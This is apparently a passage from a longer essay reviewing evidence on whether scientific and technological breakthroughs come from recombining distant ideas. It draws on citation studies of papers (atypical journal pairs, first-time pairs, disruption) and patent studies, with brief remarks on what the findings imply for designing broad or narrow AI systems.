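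Dean Keith Simonton, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, defends the view that scientific creativity is combinatorial. But he opens *Scientific Creativity* (2021) by conceding that researchers usually state the idea too loosely for it to count as "a precise scientific explanation".

### Splitting ideas into older parts

Almost anything counts as a recombination if you divide it finely enough. Teng set apart the anti-allergic drugs that contained a new functional group, but those groups are made of ordinary atoms such as carbon and hydrogen. If Teng had counted atoms, every drug would have been a recombination. Because the study used one unit throughout, it could have found that recombinations were rare. The claim that discoveries are recombinations can't be tested if its defenders switch to a finer unit whenever they meet a counterexample.

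*From Something Old to Something New* (2022) traces a version of this objection to the psychologist William James and the philosopher John Dewey. In James's example, a child who drinks lemonade for the first time tastes a single flavour, and only later learns to pick out the sourness, the sweetness and the cold. The child did not form the taste by combining those sensations, even though the cook made the drink by combining separate ingredients. Dewey argued more generally that such elements are "the products of analysis". A historian can likewise mistake the elements found by analysing a discovery for the parts its discoverers started with. Anyone who knows how Mourou and Strickland's laser works can find radar among its origins, but that doesn't prove that the two physicists began with the same parts.

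Combining ideas is also an ordinary part of thinking. The philosopher Paul Thagard, another defender of recombination, gave both "blue car" and "natural selection" as examples of it in *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* (1997). "Blue car" is an everyday phrase, while natural selection transformed biology, so something besides combining must account for the difference.

The objection has less force against claims about distance. In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick proposed that a combination is more creative the more remote its elements are. This claim could turn out to be false, since many combinations join neighbouring ideas. But someone still has to decide which elements a discovery combined, and a person who already knows the discovery can pick elements that look close together or far apart.

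### Thagard's 200 cases

Thagard later tested the claim on 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, in a chapter of his 2012 book *The cognitive science of science*. He looked for the ideas that each one combined. According to Simonton, all 200 could be analysed as combinations, although the kinds of idea varied.

The test was meant to support Thagard's combinatorial conjecture that all creativity results from combining mental representations. A representation here is a pattern of firing in a group of neurons and can stand for a word, an equation, a picture or a movement. Thagard thinks the brain joins these patterns by a mathematical operation called convolution. He compares this to braiding hair, because the strands form one braid but can be separated again.

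If the 200 cases were a random sample, finding no exceptions would be strong evidence that exceptions are rare. The true rate would probably be below 1.5%. But Thagard's definition of a representation is so broad that it is hard to think of an idea that would not qualify. He also looked only at successes. To learn whether combining helps an idea succeed, he would need to compare two proportions:

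P(combination | success) / P(combination | failure)

His result puts the top of this ratio at 1. If half of all failed ideas were combinations, the ratio would be 2, and knowing that an idea was a combination would double the odds of its success. But failed ideas seem to be combinations too. Inventors have tried to build perpetual motion machines from wheels, weights and magnets, all familiar parts. If every failure is a combination, the ratio is 1, and knowing that an idea is a combination doesn't help us predict whether it will work.

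Thagard could answer that he was looking for something all creative ideas have in common, which can be informative even if failed ideas share it. Discovering that fire needs oxygen was important, for example, although it doesn't help anyone predict which house will burn down. This is a fair defence of the conjecture as psychology, but splitting a finished invention into ideas can't establish that neurons joined them by convolution. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reviewers of *The Cognitive Science of Science* called its historical chapter brief and complained that the rest of the book contained little systematic evidence for testing such models.

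Thagard's result also doesn't measure the distance between the combined ideas. He would have found 200 combinations out of 200 whether the ideas came from neighbouring fields or distant ones.

### Selection as the explanation

One defence of recombination is that it supplies new ideas while selection explains which ones last. Every bear carries a new mixture of its parents' genes, but natural selection explains why polar bears are white. Mixing alone can't, because brown bears' genes mix too. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works similarly, through "blind variation and selective retention", in which people produce many ideas without knowing which will work, then keep the ones that do.

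Simonton has developed this theory for decades. In his 2021 version he describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the scientist thinks of it straight away is p, its eventual usefulness is u, and v is how much the scientist knows beforehand about that usefulness. Its creativity is then:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Suppose an idea is unlikely to come up at first (p = 0.2), works well (u = 0.8) and began as a hunch (v = 0.5). Its creativity is (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.32. A perpetual motion machine scores zero however original it is, because it doesn't work. Solving an equation by a standard method also scores zero, because the scientist already knows the method works. An idea must do reasonably well on all three measures to be highly creative, so such ideas should be rare.

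Thagard objected that discovery is not blind. Galileo's interests and knowledge made him far more likely to think "Jupiter has moons" than something useless like "Rome has toes". But Simonton uses "blind" to mean that people produce ideas without reliable knowledge of which will succeed, not that all ideas are equally likely. Galileo could not have known about the moons before he looked. According to *From Something Old to Something New*, the two men's views are closer than Thagard suggests, since the variations in Simonton's theory are also combinations. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) argued that the dispute had lasted more than fifty years because both sides had failed to define "creativity" and "blindness".

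The formula doesn't predict which ideas will succeed, because nobody knows u until someone has tested the idea. It is mainly a definition. Simonton does use it to predict that scientists who produce more good ideas will also produce more bad ones. This prediction is testable, but it would hold equally well if distant combinations were no better than close ones.

### Where new possibilities come from

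Selection also requires a set of options. In *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014) argue that theories of innovation explain how the fittest options survive but not how they arise. Many such theories treat invention as a search through possibilities that already exist, but Felin and colleagues think nobody could list those possibilities in advance.

Their main example is a screwdriver. You can use it to turn a screw, wedge a door open or open a tin of paint. You can also tie it to a stick to make a fishing spear, then rent the spear out for 5% of the catch. They argue that no algorithm could list all of a screwdriver's uses, so nobody can say how likely any given use is. The 200 million pairs of concepts in the earlier example don't avoid this problem, because a list of pairs of objects would include "screwdriver and stick" but not the fact that you can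 fish with them.

New things also create further possibilities. Felin and colleagues describe how water seeped into the lungs of some early fish, leaving sacs that held both air and water. These sacs could evolve into swim bladders, which help fish keep their depth. Once fish had swim bladders, bacteria could evolve to live in them. Natural selection improved the swim bladder, but did not produce it to house bacteria.

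Felin and colleagues probably claim too much when they say that no procedure could list the possibilities. A program could in principle print every ten-word sequence from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about 10^43 of them, including one that describes the screwdriver spear. But the program would not identify which sequences describe something that works, and a new idea might need a new word. A useful list is therefore impossible partly because of the familiar problem of choosing among too many candidates. Felin and colleagues accept that people can list all the options in some narrow settings. They also doubted in 2014 that artificial agents could be creative in any meaningful way, which is harder to maintain after the AI proof of 2026.

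The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden makes a related distinction in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), dividing creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted way of thinking, as when a chemist makes another member of a known family of compounds. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she counts such changes as the deepest cases of creativity.

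Simonton replies that transformational discoveries are combinations too, and gives Einstein's special theory of relativity as an example. Einstein did start from two existing ideas: that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that light always travels at the same speed in empty space. But these seemed to contradict each other. Einstein reconciled them by giving up an assumption physicists took for granted, that two events which are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone. You can describe the theory as a combination, but that description omits this step, which was the hardest.

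The economist Brian Arthur is often cited in support of recombination because he describes technologies as built from earlier technologies. A jet engine contains a compressor and a turbine, and each of these has parts of its own. His paper *The structure of invention* (2007) explains more fully how inventors find the parts. They begin with a principle, such as stretching a pulse before amplifying it, and then look for parts that will make it work. Each part may raise a new problem, so they have to look again. When their fibre and gratings didn't match, for example, Mourou's group borrowed Martínez's telescope. On this account, the problem explains why inventors combine certain parts, and the parts can come from near or far.

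Arthur also allows for inventions that begin with a newly discovered natural effect. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 when a screen in his laboratory glowed unexpectedly, and doctors soon used them to look at broken bones. The medical use combined X-rays with photography, but the X-rays themselves were a new component. One new component can matter a great deal, because adding it to a stock of 20,000 creates 20,000 new pairs. It need not come from distant knowledge, and some patent evidence suggests that inventions which open new topics tend to come from local search.

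### Four tests

Sceptics have shown that the claim about distant knowledge is easy to state in a form that nothing could refute. They haven't shown that every form of it is like this. A study could test the claim properly if it met four conditions:

- The researchers choose the components before they look at which ideas succeeded, and use the same kind of component for all of them.
- They measure distance from records that predate each idea, without knowing its outcome.
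- They include the ideas that failed.
- Something other than the scientists' own choices changes the distance, so that the researchers can see whether success changes with it.

The last condition matters because, in the imaginary set of 10,000 papers, distant combinations could have become breakthroughs nine times as often as the other papers simply because better scientists read more widely. To test whether exposure to distant knowledge itself helps, a funder could randomly assign some researchers to spend a month with a group in a distant field and others to spend a month with a group in their own field, then compare their later work.

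Galileo's discovery of the moons of Jupiter is a famous case that does badly on these tests. In January 1610 he looked at Jupiter through a telescope, saw small points of light that changed position from night to night, and concluded that they were orbiting the planet.

Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons can be described as a combination of either near or distant knowledge, because nobody fixed the components beforehand. If the components are the concepts "Jupiter" and "moon", both come from astronomy and the distance is tiny. If they are the spyglass and the study of planets, Galileo combined the craft of Dutch spectacle makers with astronomy, which seem far apart.

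Suppose we choose lenses and planets as the two subjects. The distance between them before news of the telescope spread in 1608 would depend on whether we measured it in books or in workshop practice. They were closer in books, because in 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler had published a work on optics in astronomy that also explained how spectacles correct poor sight.

The English mathematician Thomas Harriot tried the same combination with less success. He drew the Moon through a telescope in the summer of 1609, months before Galileo looked at Jupiter, but did not find Jupiter's moons until after Galileo had announced them. Harriot's early telescope magnified about six times and Galileo's about twenty. Both men had applied lenses to astronomy, so the combination can't explain why Galileo found the moons first, but his better lenses probably can.

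The arrival of the telescope is the closest thing we have to an experimental intervention. It brought lens makers' work to astronomers, but it also let astronomers see things that had been invisible. We can't separate these two effects historically, because no astronomer gained the new contact with lens making without also gaining the better view.

Swanson's fish oil hypothesis is a better case, because he chose the two sets of articles and checked the citations between them before anyone had tested it in a trial. But his few published cases can't show how often such hypotheses fail, or whether closer links would have worked as well. Large sets of papers and patents can provide many more cases, including unsuccessful ones, though they leave out ideas that nobody wrote down.

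### If the sceptics are right

The case for general AI assumes that the most valuable discoveries depend on connections between distant fields. If distance does not matter, that assumption is false, but the benefit of linking specialists would also be in doubt. The evidence about recombination would then give no reason to prefer either approach.

Developers would have to choose between broad and narrow systems on other grounds. Broad training might still make a system better at reasoning within a single field, as MIRI's argument about medicine suggests, and narrow systems might be cheaper or safer. If Simonton is right about selection, either kind of system would benefit from quick and reliable ways to test its ideas. Boden thinks AI can model all three kinds of creativity, including the kind that changes the rules, but a system might do that in one field without knowing any other.

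## Whether high-impact papers join unusual sources

Researchers who study published papers can meet some of the sceptics' conditions by choosing the components in advance, applying the same measure to every paper and including the papers that nobody noticed. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) did this for 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. It found that the most highly cited papers draw mainly on very conventional combinations of earlier work and add a few unusual ones.

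### How to score a combination

The components in this study are the journals that a paper cites, with each journal standing for an area of knowledge. The method has four steps:

1. List a paper's references and form every possible pair. Five references make ten pairs.
2. Replace each article with the journal that published it, and count how often each pair of journals occurs in all papers from that year. The database covered 15,613 journals, which allow about 122 million pairs.
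3. Shuffle the citations. A program repeatedly picks two citations and swaps the articles they point to, so that every paper keeps the same number of references and receives the same number of citations. Ten shuffled versions of the database show how often each pair would occur by chance, and how much that number varies.
4. Compare the real count with the chance count:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

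A positive score means the pair is conventional, and a negative score means it is atypical, or rarer than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal Tetrahedron scored 21.55 with Experientia and −17.67 with Life Sciences.

Raw counts would be misleading because some journals receive far more citations than others. In 1995, papers cited the Journal of Climate together with Nature 2,720 times, and Monthly Weather Review with Nature 2,226 times. The counts are similar, but the first pair scored about 47 and the second about −25, because chance would have produced more than 2,226 pairings of Nature with Monthly Weather Review.

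In an example with invented numbers, a laser paper cites five articles, one each from the journals Lasers, Optics, Photonics, Spectroscopy and Radar. Lasers and Optics occur together 5,100 times that year, compared with an average of 300 in the shuffled versions (standard deviation 20). Lasers and Radar occur together 40 times, compared with a shuffled average of 100 (standard deviation 10).

Lasers and Optics: z = (5,100 − 300) / 20 = 240

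Lasers and Radar: z = (40 − 100) / 10 = −6

Suppose the ten pairs, from lowest to highest, score −6, −4, −3, −1, 110, 120, 130, 150, 180 and 240. Uzzi and colleagues summarise each paper by two of its scores. The median, here 115, shows how conventional the bulk of the paper is. The 10th percentile, here −6, shows whether the paper also has an atypical part.

All four negative scores in this example come from the radar reference. In a paper with 20 references, one unusual source appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, or a tenth. So about one unusual reference in twenty can be enough to give a paper an atypical part.

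A journal pair can cross disciplines without being atypical. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of cross-disciplinary pairs were atypical. The others occurred together more often than chance predicts, presumably because many disciplines regularly borrow from their neighbours.

### Mostly conventional, with an unusual part

By this measure, science is extremely conventional. Half of all papers in the 1990s had a median score above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero, down from 3.54% in the 1980s. Many more papers, about 41%, had a 10th percentile below zero, meaning that at least some of their combinations were atypical.

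Uzzi and colleagues defined a hit paper as one in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. They sorted papers into four groups by whether a paper's median was in the upper or lower half of all papers and whether its 10th percentile was below zero.

| Bulk of the paper | Atypical part? | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | Yes | 9.11 |
| More conventional half | No | 5.82 |
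| Less conventional half | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional half | No | 2.05 |

By definition, 5 papers in 100 are hits, and conventional papers with an atypical part were nearly twice as likely as average to be hits. At every level of conventionality, papers with an atypical part had higher impact than those without one. In both groups, impact was highest among papers more conventional than roughly 85 to 95% of all others.

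These results don't show that more distant sources are better. Papers with an atypical part but a less conventional bulk did barely better than average. The comparison also records only whether the 10th percentile was below zero, so it can't show whether a score of −60 is better than −6. Even the less conventional half includes papers whose typical pair is far more common than chance, such as a 1990s paper with a median of 50. Papers made up mainly of atypical pairs are too rare for us to learn much about them from these four groups.

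Even in the best group, about 91% of papers were not hits. The pattern would therefore be useful to a scientist choosing a project, but it would not identify which unusual source to add.

In AI design, the pattern fits a system that knows one field very well and takes a little from others. This could be a general model, or a specialist system with a component that uses broad but shallow knowledge to link it to other fields. Reference lists don't show which is better, because they don't record how well the authors understood what they cited.

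### Does the pattern hold within disciplines?

The study's chance model shuffles citations across all of science without regard to discipline, so it can swap a physicist's reference to quantum mechanics for one about insects. Physicists don't choose references that way, so ordinary pairs within physics look very conventional and many pairs that cross disciplines look atypical.

In *Co-citations in context*, Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) measured how unrealistic it is to shuffle references at random across all of science. About 80% of the references in physical sciences papers are to the physical sciences, but if they were chosen at random, only about 35% would be. One set of applied physics papers had a single reference to genetics before a shuffle and 1,496 after it.

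They repeated the analysis for applied physics, immunology and metabolism, this time shuffling only the references that papers in each field cited. This roughly halved the mismatch between the chance model and the real citations. In immunology, 28.6% of the journal pairs switched between conventional and atypical.

The results then differed between fields. Hits in immunology and metabolism still tended to be conventional papers, but an atypical part did not reliably help. In applied physics an atypical part did help, and it mattered more than conventionality. Even within one field the ranking was unstable. Among applied physics papers from 1995, the less conventional papers with an atypical part had the highest hit rate, at 12.3%, compared with 10.9% for conventional papers with an atypical part. In 1985 and 2005 the order was reversed. (Hits here are the top 10% of papers.)

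Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans had raised similar doubts in 2014, using another database. According to Bradley and colleagues, they too found that highly cited papers were more likely to be conventional with an atypical part, but that such papers had the highest hit rate in only 64.4% of the 243 fields in the original study. They also found that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. These journals publish work from every field, so a weather researcher who cites an article in Nature may be citing another weather researcher.

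The pattern for science as a whole still stands after this criticism, since Bradley and colleagues reproduced it with their own shuffling program. The claim that the pattern holds in nearly every field looks much weaker. But three fields are a small sample, and they warn that their own chance model may not be realistic either.

Shuffling citations within a field also means testing whether a pair of journals is unusual for that field. If immunologists regularly cite statistics journals, then pairing an immunology journal with a statistics journal counts as conventional, even though it takes knowledge of both fields. A measure of atypical pairs leaves out this routine borrowing, which also matters for how broad an AI must be.

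### Journals cited together for the first time

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter test of novelty. They looked for pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, then weighted each new pair by how difficult it was to make. A pair is easy to make if papers already cite each of the two journals alongside the same other journals. The difficulty is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the lists of journals each one has been cited with. Drexler's matching program could also use cosine similarity to measure nearness.

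In their illustration, the first journal occurs 3, 0 and 5 times with three possible partners, and the second occurs 6, 2 and 3 times with the same three. If those were their only partners, the calculation would be:

difficulty = 1 − (3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) / (√34 × √49) = 1 − 33 / 40.8 = 0.19

This pair would be fairly easy to make. Two journals that share no partners have a difficulty of 1. A paper's score is the sum of the difficulties of its new pairs.

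They illustrate the score with a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a cutting blade inside an electron microscope. The microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, the blade shaves off a thin slice, and the microscope scans the layer underneath. This lets researchers trace the connections between nerve cells. Both devices already existed, so the invention was a recombination in the ordinary sense. The paper cited 19 journals, making 171 pairs, of which 9 were new. Its score of 8.99 put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty, but it didn't reach the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

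All nine new pairs involved the journal Nature Materials, which began publication only in 2002. Some of the measured novelty may therefore come from the journal being new rather than from a new connection between fields.

For their main analysis, Wang and colleagues took research articles published in 2001 and followed them for 14 years. Of these papers, 89% made no new pairs. They compared this group with the most novel 1% of papers in each field, adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration.

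The highly novel papers had about 40% higher odds than ordinary papers of being in the top 1% by citations. If 1 in 100 ordinary papers reaches the top 1%, about 1.4 in 100 highly novel papers would. They were also riskier. Their odds of landing in the top 10% rather than the middle 80% were 17% higher than those of ordinary papers, and so were their odds of landing in the bottom 10% rather than the middle 80%. Wang and colleagues took their statistical model of this spread from Lee Fleming's work on patents.

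Highly novel papers were at first less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited, and had a clear advantage only from the fourth year. They appeared in journals whose Impact Factor (the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year) was about 18% lower than that of journals publishing comparable papers. An institution that judges research by its citations in the first two or three years would therefore tend to undervalue highly novel work.

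Highly novel papers had 62% higher odds of being in the top 1% by citations from other fields, but no clear advantage in their own. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because researchers in the home field resist new approaches. A paper joining two fields may also collect more citations because it has more potential readers, even if it is no greater an advance.

To exclude trivial pairs, the main measure counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. This rule uses information from after publication, so the measure could favour success by leaving out combinations that did not catch on. The researchers report that their results held without this rule, which removes much of the concern.

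Other measures have given less encouraging results. Wang and colleagues cite work by Pierre Azoulay and others, who looked for unusual pairs among the subject headings that librarians assign to medical papers. Papers with more unusual pairs were cited by a broader range of work but received fewer citations in total.

### Do the scores match what experts call new?

If these scores measure novelty, they should be higher for papers that experts consider new. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (2019) tested this with F1000Prime, a service in which specialists recommend biomedical papers and give them labels such as "new finding" or "confirmation". The score based on atypical pairs agreed with the experts better than the score based on first-time pairs did, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026).

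Zhao and colleagues then ran a similar test on papers from the journal PLoS ONE. They took 874 papers to which experts had given at least one of four labels that suggest novelty, and matched each with an unlabelled paper from the same issue and discipline that had the same number of authors. On the score based on atypical pairs, papers labelled as having an interesting hypothesis, a new drug target or a technical advance looked more atypical than their matches, but only the result for drug targets was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Papers labelled "new finding", by far the largest group, looked slightly more conventional than their matches. The analysis also counted each labelled paper five times, once for each round of matching, so even these results are less certain than they appear.

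Zhao and colleagues were proposing a rival measure, based on the distances between medical subject headings. It did better on individual labels, but across all the labelled papers it also showed hardly any difference. On average, 13.8% of the pairs of headings in labelled papers were distant, compared with 13.5% in the matched papers.

Some of this disagreement is what the sceptics would expect. A paper reporting a finding as new as Röntgen's X-rays might cite only the usual physics journals. Experts who call a paper new are often responding to its result, which a list of references doesn't show. The matched papers are also an imperfect comparison, because experts had not judged them to lack novelty and may never have read them.

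### Variety, balance and disparity

Researchers often describe a paper as "interdisciplinary", but this can mean several things. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, separated three of them:

- Variety is how many disciplines a paper cites.
- Balance is how evenly its references are spread among them.
- Disparity is how different those disciplines are from one another.

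Suppose one paper has 18 references to optics, one to radar and one to chemistry, while another has seven to optics, seven to radar and six to chemistry. The two have the same variety and disparity, but the second has far more balance. A third paper that cited optics, spectroscopy and photonics would have the same variety but much less disparity.

A study of about 647,000 papers from 2001 found that, among papers in the same journal, citations over 13 years increased with variety and disparity but decreased with balance. This agrees with the finding about atypical pairs, since a paper that stays mainly in one field and borrows a little from others has high variety and low balance. The gain from disparity shrank as disparity grew, which suggests that sources from very remote fields bring less and less extra benefit.

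Over the first three years, however, variety and disparity were both associated with fewer citations. This agrees with the finding that papers with first-time pairs are recognised late. The agreement is reassuring but not surprising, because both studies used papers from 2001 and the same database.

The distinction between variety and balance helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether interdisciplinary work has more impact. A study that mainly measures balance could associate interdisciplinarity with lower impact, while a study that measures variety associates it with higher impact in the same papers.

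### Disruption

Papers with similar citation counts can make very different contributions. Two physics papers each had over 8,000 citations. One started a subject by introducing self-organised criticality, the idea that systems such as sandpiles naturally settle at the edge of collapse. The other reported an early observation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted some seventy years before.

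The disruption index tries to capture this difference. It sorts later papers into those that cite only the new paper (i), those that cite both the new paper and its references (j), and those that cite only the references (k):

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references. Then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. A score near 1 means the new paper has replaced its sources in later work, and a negative score means it mostly extended them. The paper on self-organised criticality scores 0.86, and the one on the condensate scores −0.58.

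Lin, Evans and Wu (2022), in *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, compared this index with the atypicality of each paper's sources. Of the papers whose median pair of sources was atypical, 61% were disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional papers. The mix of sources that favours disruption therefore differs from the mix that favours citations, which is mostly conventional. But only 2.3% of papers were this atypical, and across all papers the correlation between the median score and disruption was −0.05. The link was also weaker in physics, chemistry and biology than in computer science and engineering. Disruption scores typically took ten years to settle.

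Lin and colleagues' examples suggest that disruption has little to do with importance. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 for disruption. David Baltimore's 1970 paper, which reported that genetic information can pass from RNA to DNA, scores −0.47 and drew on thoroughly conventional sources, yet Baltimore won a Nobel Prize for it five years later. Even Watson and Crick's paper had a median slightly above zero, so it was not highly atypical by the study's definition.

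Part of the link between atypical sources and disruption may also come from how the disruption score is calculated. If a biologist cites an article from a meteorology journal, later biologists who build on the paper have little reason to cite that article too. This keeps j low and raises the score, whether or not the paper changed biology.

The result is also disputed. In 2025, researchers measured atypicality by the 10th percentile instead of the median and found the opposite relationship. The change of measure may not fully explain the disagreement, because Lin and colleagues had also tried the 10th percentile on papers from 1970 and got results that agreed with their main finding.

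### Two recent studies that say less about distance

*The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (James, Rodriguez and Miller, 2025) analysed over 15 million papers and found that those with more references receive more citations. It uses the number of references to measure how broad and diverse a paper's knowledge base is, and so presents the result as support for the view that breakthroughs recombine distant ideas. By that measure, a paper citing 60 articles from one optics journal has a broader base than a paper citing 20 articles from 20 fields. The study therefore provides no evidence about distance, but the link it found between references and citations shows why the other researchers were right to adjust for the number of references.

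Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, asked which kinds of novelty are associated with more citations. They used a language model to read the introductions of 15,322 papers in Nature Communications and record whether each paper claimed a new theory, a new method or new results. About 61% claimed only new results and 37% claimed all three. Papers that claimed more kinds of novelty did not do better. Those that claimed only new results received about 19% more citations over five years and had 43% higher odds of being in the top 1% of their field.

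This study did not measure distance either, and it relied on authors' claims about their own work. Its five-year window may also have been too short for papers that combine several kinds of novelty, if they gain recognition as slowly as papers with first-time pairs. But the study gives another reason to doubt that more novelty brings more impact.

### Citations, breakthroughs and causes

Five per cent of 17.9 million papers is about 900,000, far more than anyone would count as breakthroughs in that time. The 1% threshold used for first-time pairs is stricter, but still far looser than most people's idea of a breakthrough. A pattern among well-cited papers might not hold for the handful that change a field. Citations also depend on the size of the field and the authors' reputation, as well as the importance of the discovery. Many researchers cite a paper only because they used its method.

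References are an equally imperfect record of where an idea came from. Scientists add some to please a reviewer or to place their work in a tradition, and some of their real sources never appear. If Mourou did get his idea from a popular article about radar, he had no need to cite it, and a conversation over lunch would leave no record.

Even perfect measures would show only that unusual sources and success are correlated, perhaps because better scientists and well-funded teams read more widely. Unusual combinations can also be a sign that, for example, the authors come from outside the field. Feng Shi and James Evans have studied such outsiders.

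Wang and colleagues argued that high quality would explain the eventual success of novel papers, but not their slow start or their appearance in less prominent journals. This counts against quality as the only explanation. But if novel papers were better on average and also met resistance, they would start slowly and finish well, as Wang and colleagues observed.

Resistance to novel work could also distort the sample of published papers. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and others, in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. If journal reviewers behave similarly, a paper with unusual sources has to be better than an ordinary one to be published. Published papers with unusual sources would then do well even if such sources did nothing for the average project, because the weaker attempts were never published.

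None of these studies ran the last of the four tests, which was to change the sources scientists used and observe the effect. The novelty measures can't replace such an experiment, because a scientist could raise a paper's score by adding one reference to an unrelated journal without improving the paper.

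## Whether distant combinations produce better patents or only more variable ones

Patents provide a second large record of recombination, closer to practical use than papers. Lee Fleming used them in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001) to study why invention is so unpredictable. He found that inventions from new combinations are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness. Wang and colleagues later found a similar spread among novel papers.

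### Familiar parts and familiar combinations

The patent office usually files an invention under several subclasses, which are narrow technical categories. Fleming treated these as the components of the invention and measured how familiar they were. For each subclass, he counted the earlier patents that used it, giving recent ones more weight:

weight = e^(−t/5)

Here t is the number of years between the two patent applications. A patent filed one year earlier counts as 0.82, one filed five years earlier as 0.37 and one filed twenty years earlier as 0.02. Component familiarity is the average of these totals across a patent's subclasses. Combination familiarity is a similar total that includes only earlier patents with the same combination of subclasses. A third measure counts every earlier use of the combination equally, regardless of age, because inventors may eventually exhaust a combination.

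A patent can therefore join two familiar components in an unfamiliar way, as a patent on stretching laser pulses might have done in 1985. These measures capture how rarely inventors have used the components together. They don't show whether the components come from different fields, so a new pairing of two neighbouring subclasses can look as unfamiliar as a pairing of radar and lasers.

Fleming measured usefulness by the citations a patent received from later patents. An ordinary statistical model would estimate only how familiarity changes the average number of citations, μ. His model also estimated how familiarity changes their dispersion, α, which affects the variance:

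variance = μ + αμ²

Suppose familiar combinations average 5 citations with α = 0.5, while new ones average 4 with α = 1. The variance is 17.5 for the familiar combinations and 20 for the new ones, even though the new ones have the lower average.

According to AcaWiki's summary of Fleming's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, familiar components and familiar combinations were both associated with more useful inventions, although heavy cumulative use of a combination made it less useful. Familiar combinations also gave more predictable results. Fleming had expected familiar components to do the same, but they did not, and beyond a certain point reusing them made the results more variable.

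AcaWiki suggests that the most effective inventions may be very new combinations of familiar, frequently used components. Sam Arts and Reinhilde Veugelers later found that combining familiar knowledge in unprecedented ways made breakthroughs more likely and failures less likely, according to *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions* (Ke, Teng and Min, 2024). If so, inventors who use well-understood parts can get some of the benefit of a new combination without accepting more failures.

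### Why a lower average can yield more breakthroughs

Suppose that the value of an idea follows a bell curve. Ideas from near search, which combines closely related knowledge, have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ideas from far search, which combines distant knowledge, have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. To find the chance that a far idea exceeds a threshold T, we calculate how many standard deviations T lies above the average:

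(T + 0.5) / 2

For T = 3 this is 1.75, which a far idea exceeds about 4.0% of the time. A near idea has to be 3 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 0.13% of the time.

| Threshold | Near ideas above it | Far ideas above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4.0% |

Near and far search are equally likely to produce an idea that clears a threshold of 0.5. Near search is more likely to clear any lower threshold, and far search any higher one. At a threshold of 3, far search produces about 30 times as many breakthroughs as near search. It also produces more disasters, since 10.6% of far ideas fall below −3, compared with 0.13% of near ones.

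These figures are illustrative and depend on the assumed bell curve and its spread. If far ideas had a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 2, only about 0.07% would exceed 3, and near search would produce more breakthroughs. Citations also don't follow a bell curve, because most patents receive few and none can receive fewer than zero. Fleming's type of model, applied to the earlier example with averages of 5 and 4 citations, gives familiar combinations a 0.8% chance of at least 20 citations and new ones a 1.2% chance. New combinations are still ahead, but by a factor of 1.4 rather than 30. Knowing that new combinations are more variable is therefore not enough to predict how many more breakthroughs they will produce.

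### New topics from nearby knowledge

Citations may measure how useful a patent is but not how new its idea was. Kaplan and Vakili (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, separated the two by detecting new ideas from the wording of patents. They studied 2,826 American patents on fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules discovered in 1985, and on carbon nanotubes, a related material.

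Kaplan and Vakili used topic modelling, in which a program looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It might put "electrode", "charge" and "lithium" into one topic, then estimate that a patent abstract is 60% about this topic and 40% about another. They set the number of topics at 100 and asked three nanotechnology experts to name them. The topics ranged from transistors to reinforced golf balls. A patent counted as opening a topic if the topic made up at least 20% of its abstract and the inventors applied for it within a year of the topic's first appearance. The 20% cut-off best matched the experts' own choice of the first patent on each topic. By this test, 189 patents opened new topics.

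They measured distance by comparing a patent's technology class with the classes of the earlier patents it cited. A citation within the same class scored 0, one to an entirely different part of the classification scored 1, and intermediate distances scored 0.33 or 0.66. They also measured diversity, meaning how widely the citations spread across classes.

Patents that opened new topics drew on closer, less diverse knowledge than other patents did. Kaplan and Vakili argue that this is because inventors need to know a field deeply to notice its anomalies and see which of its assumptions to break. The finding is evidence against the idea that new lines of work usually start by joining distant fields.

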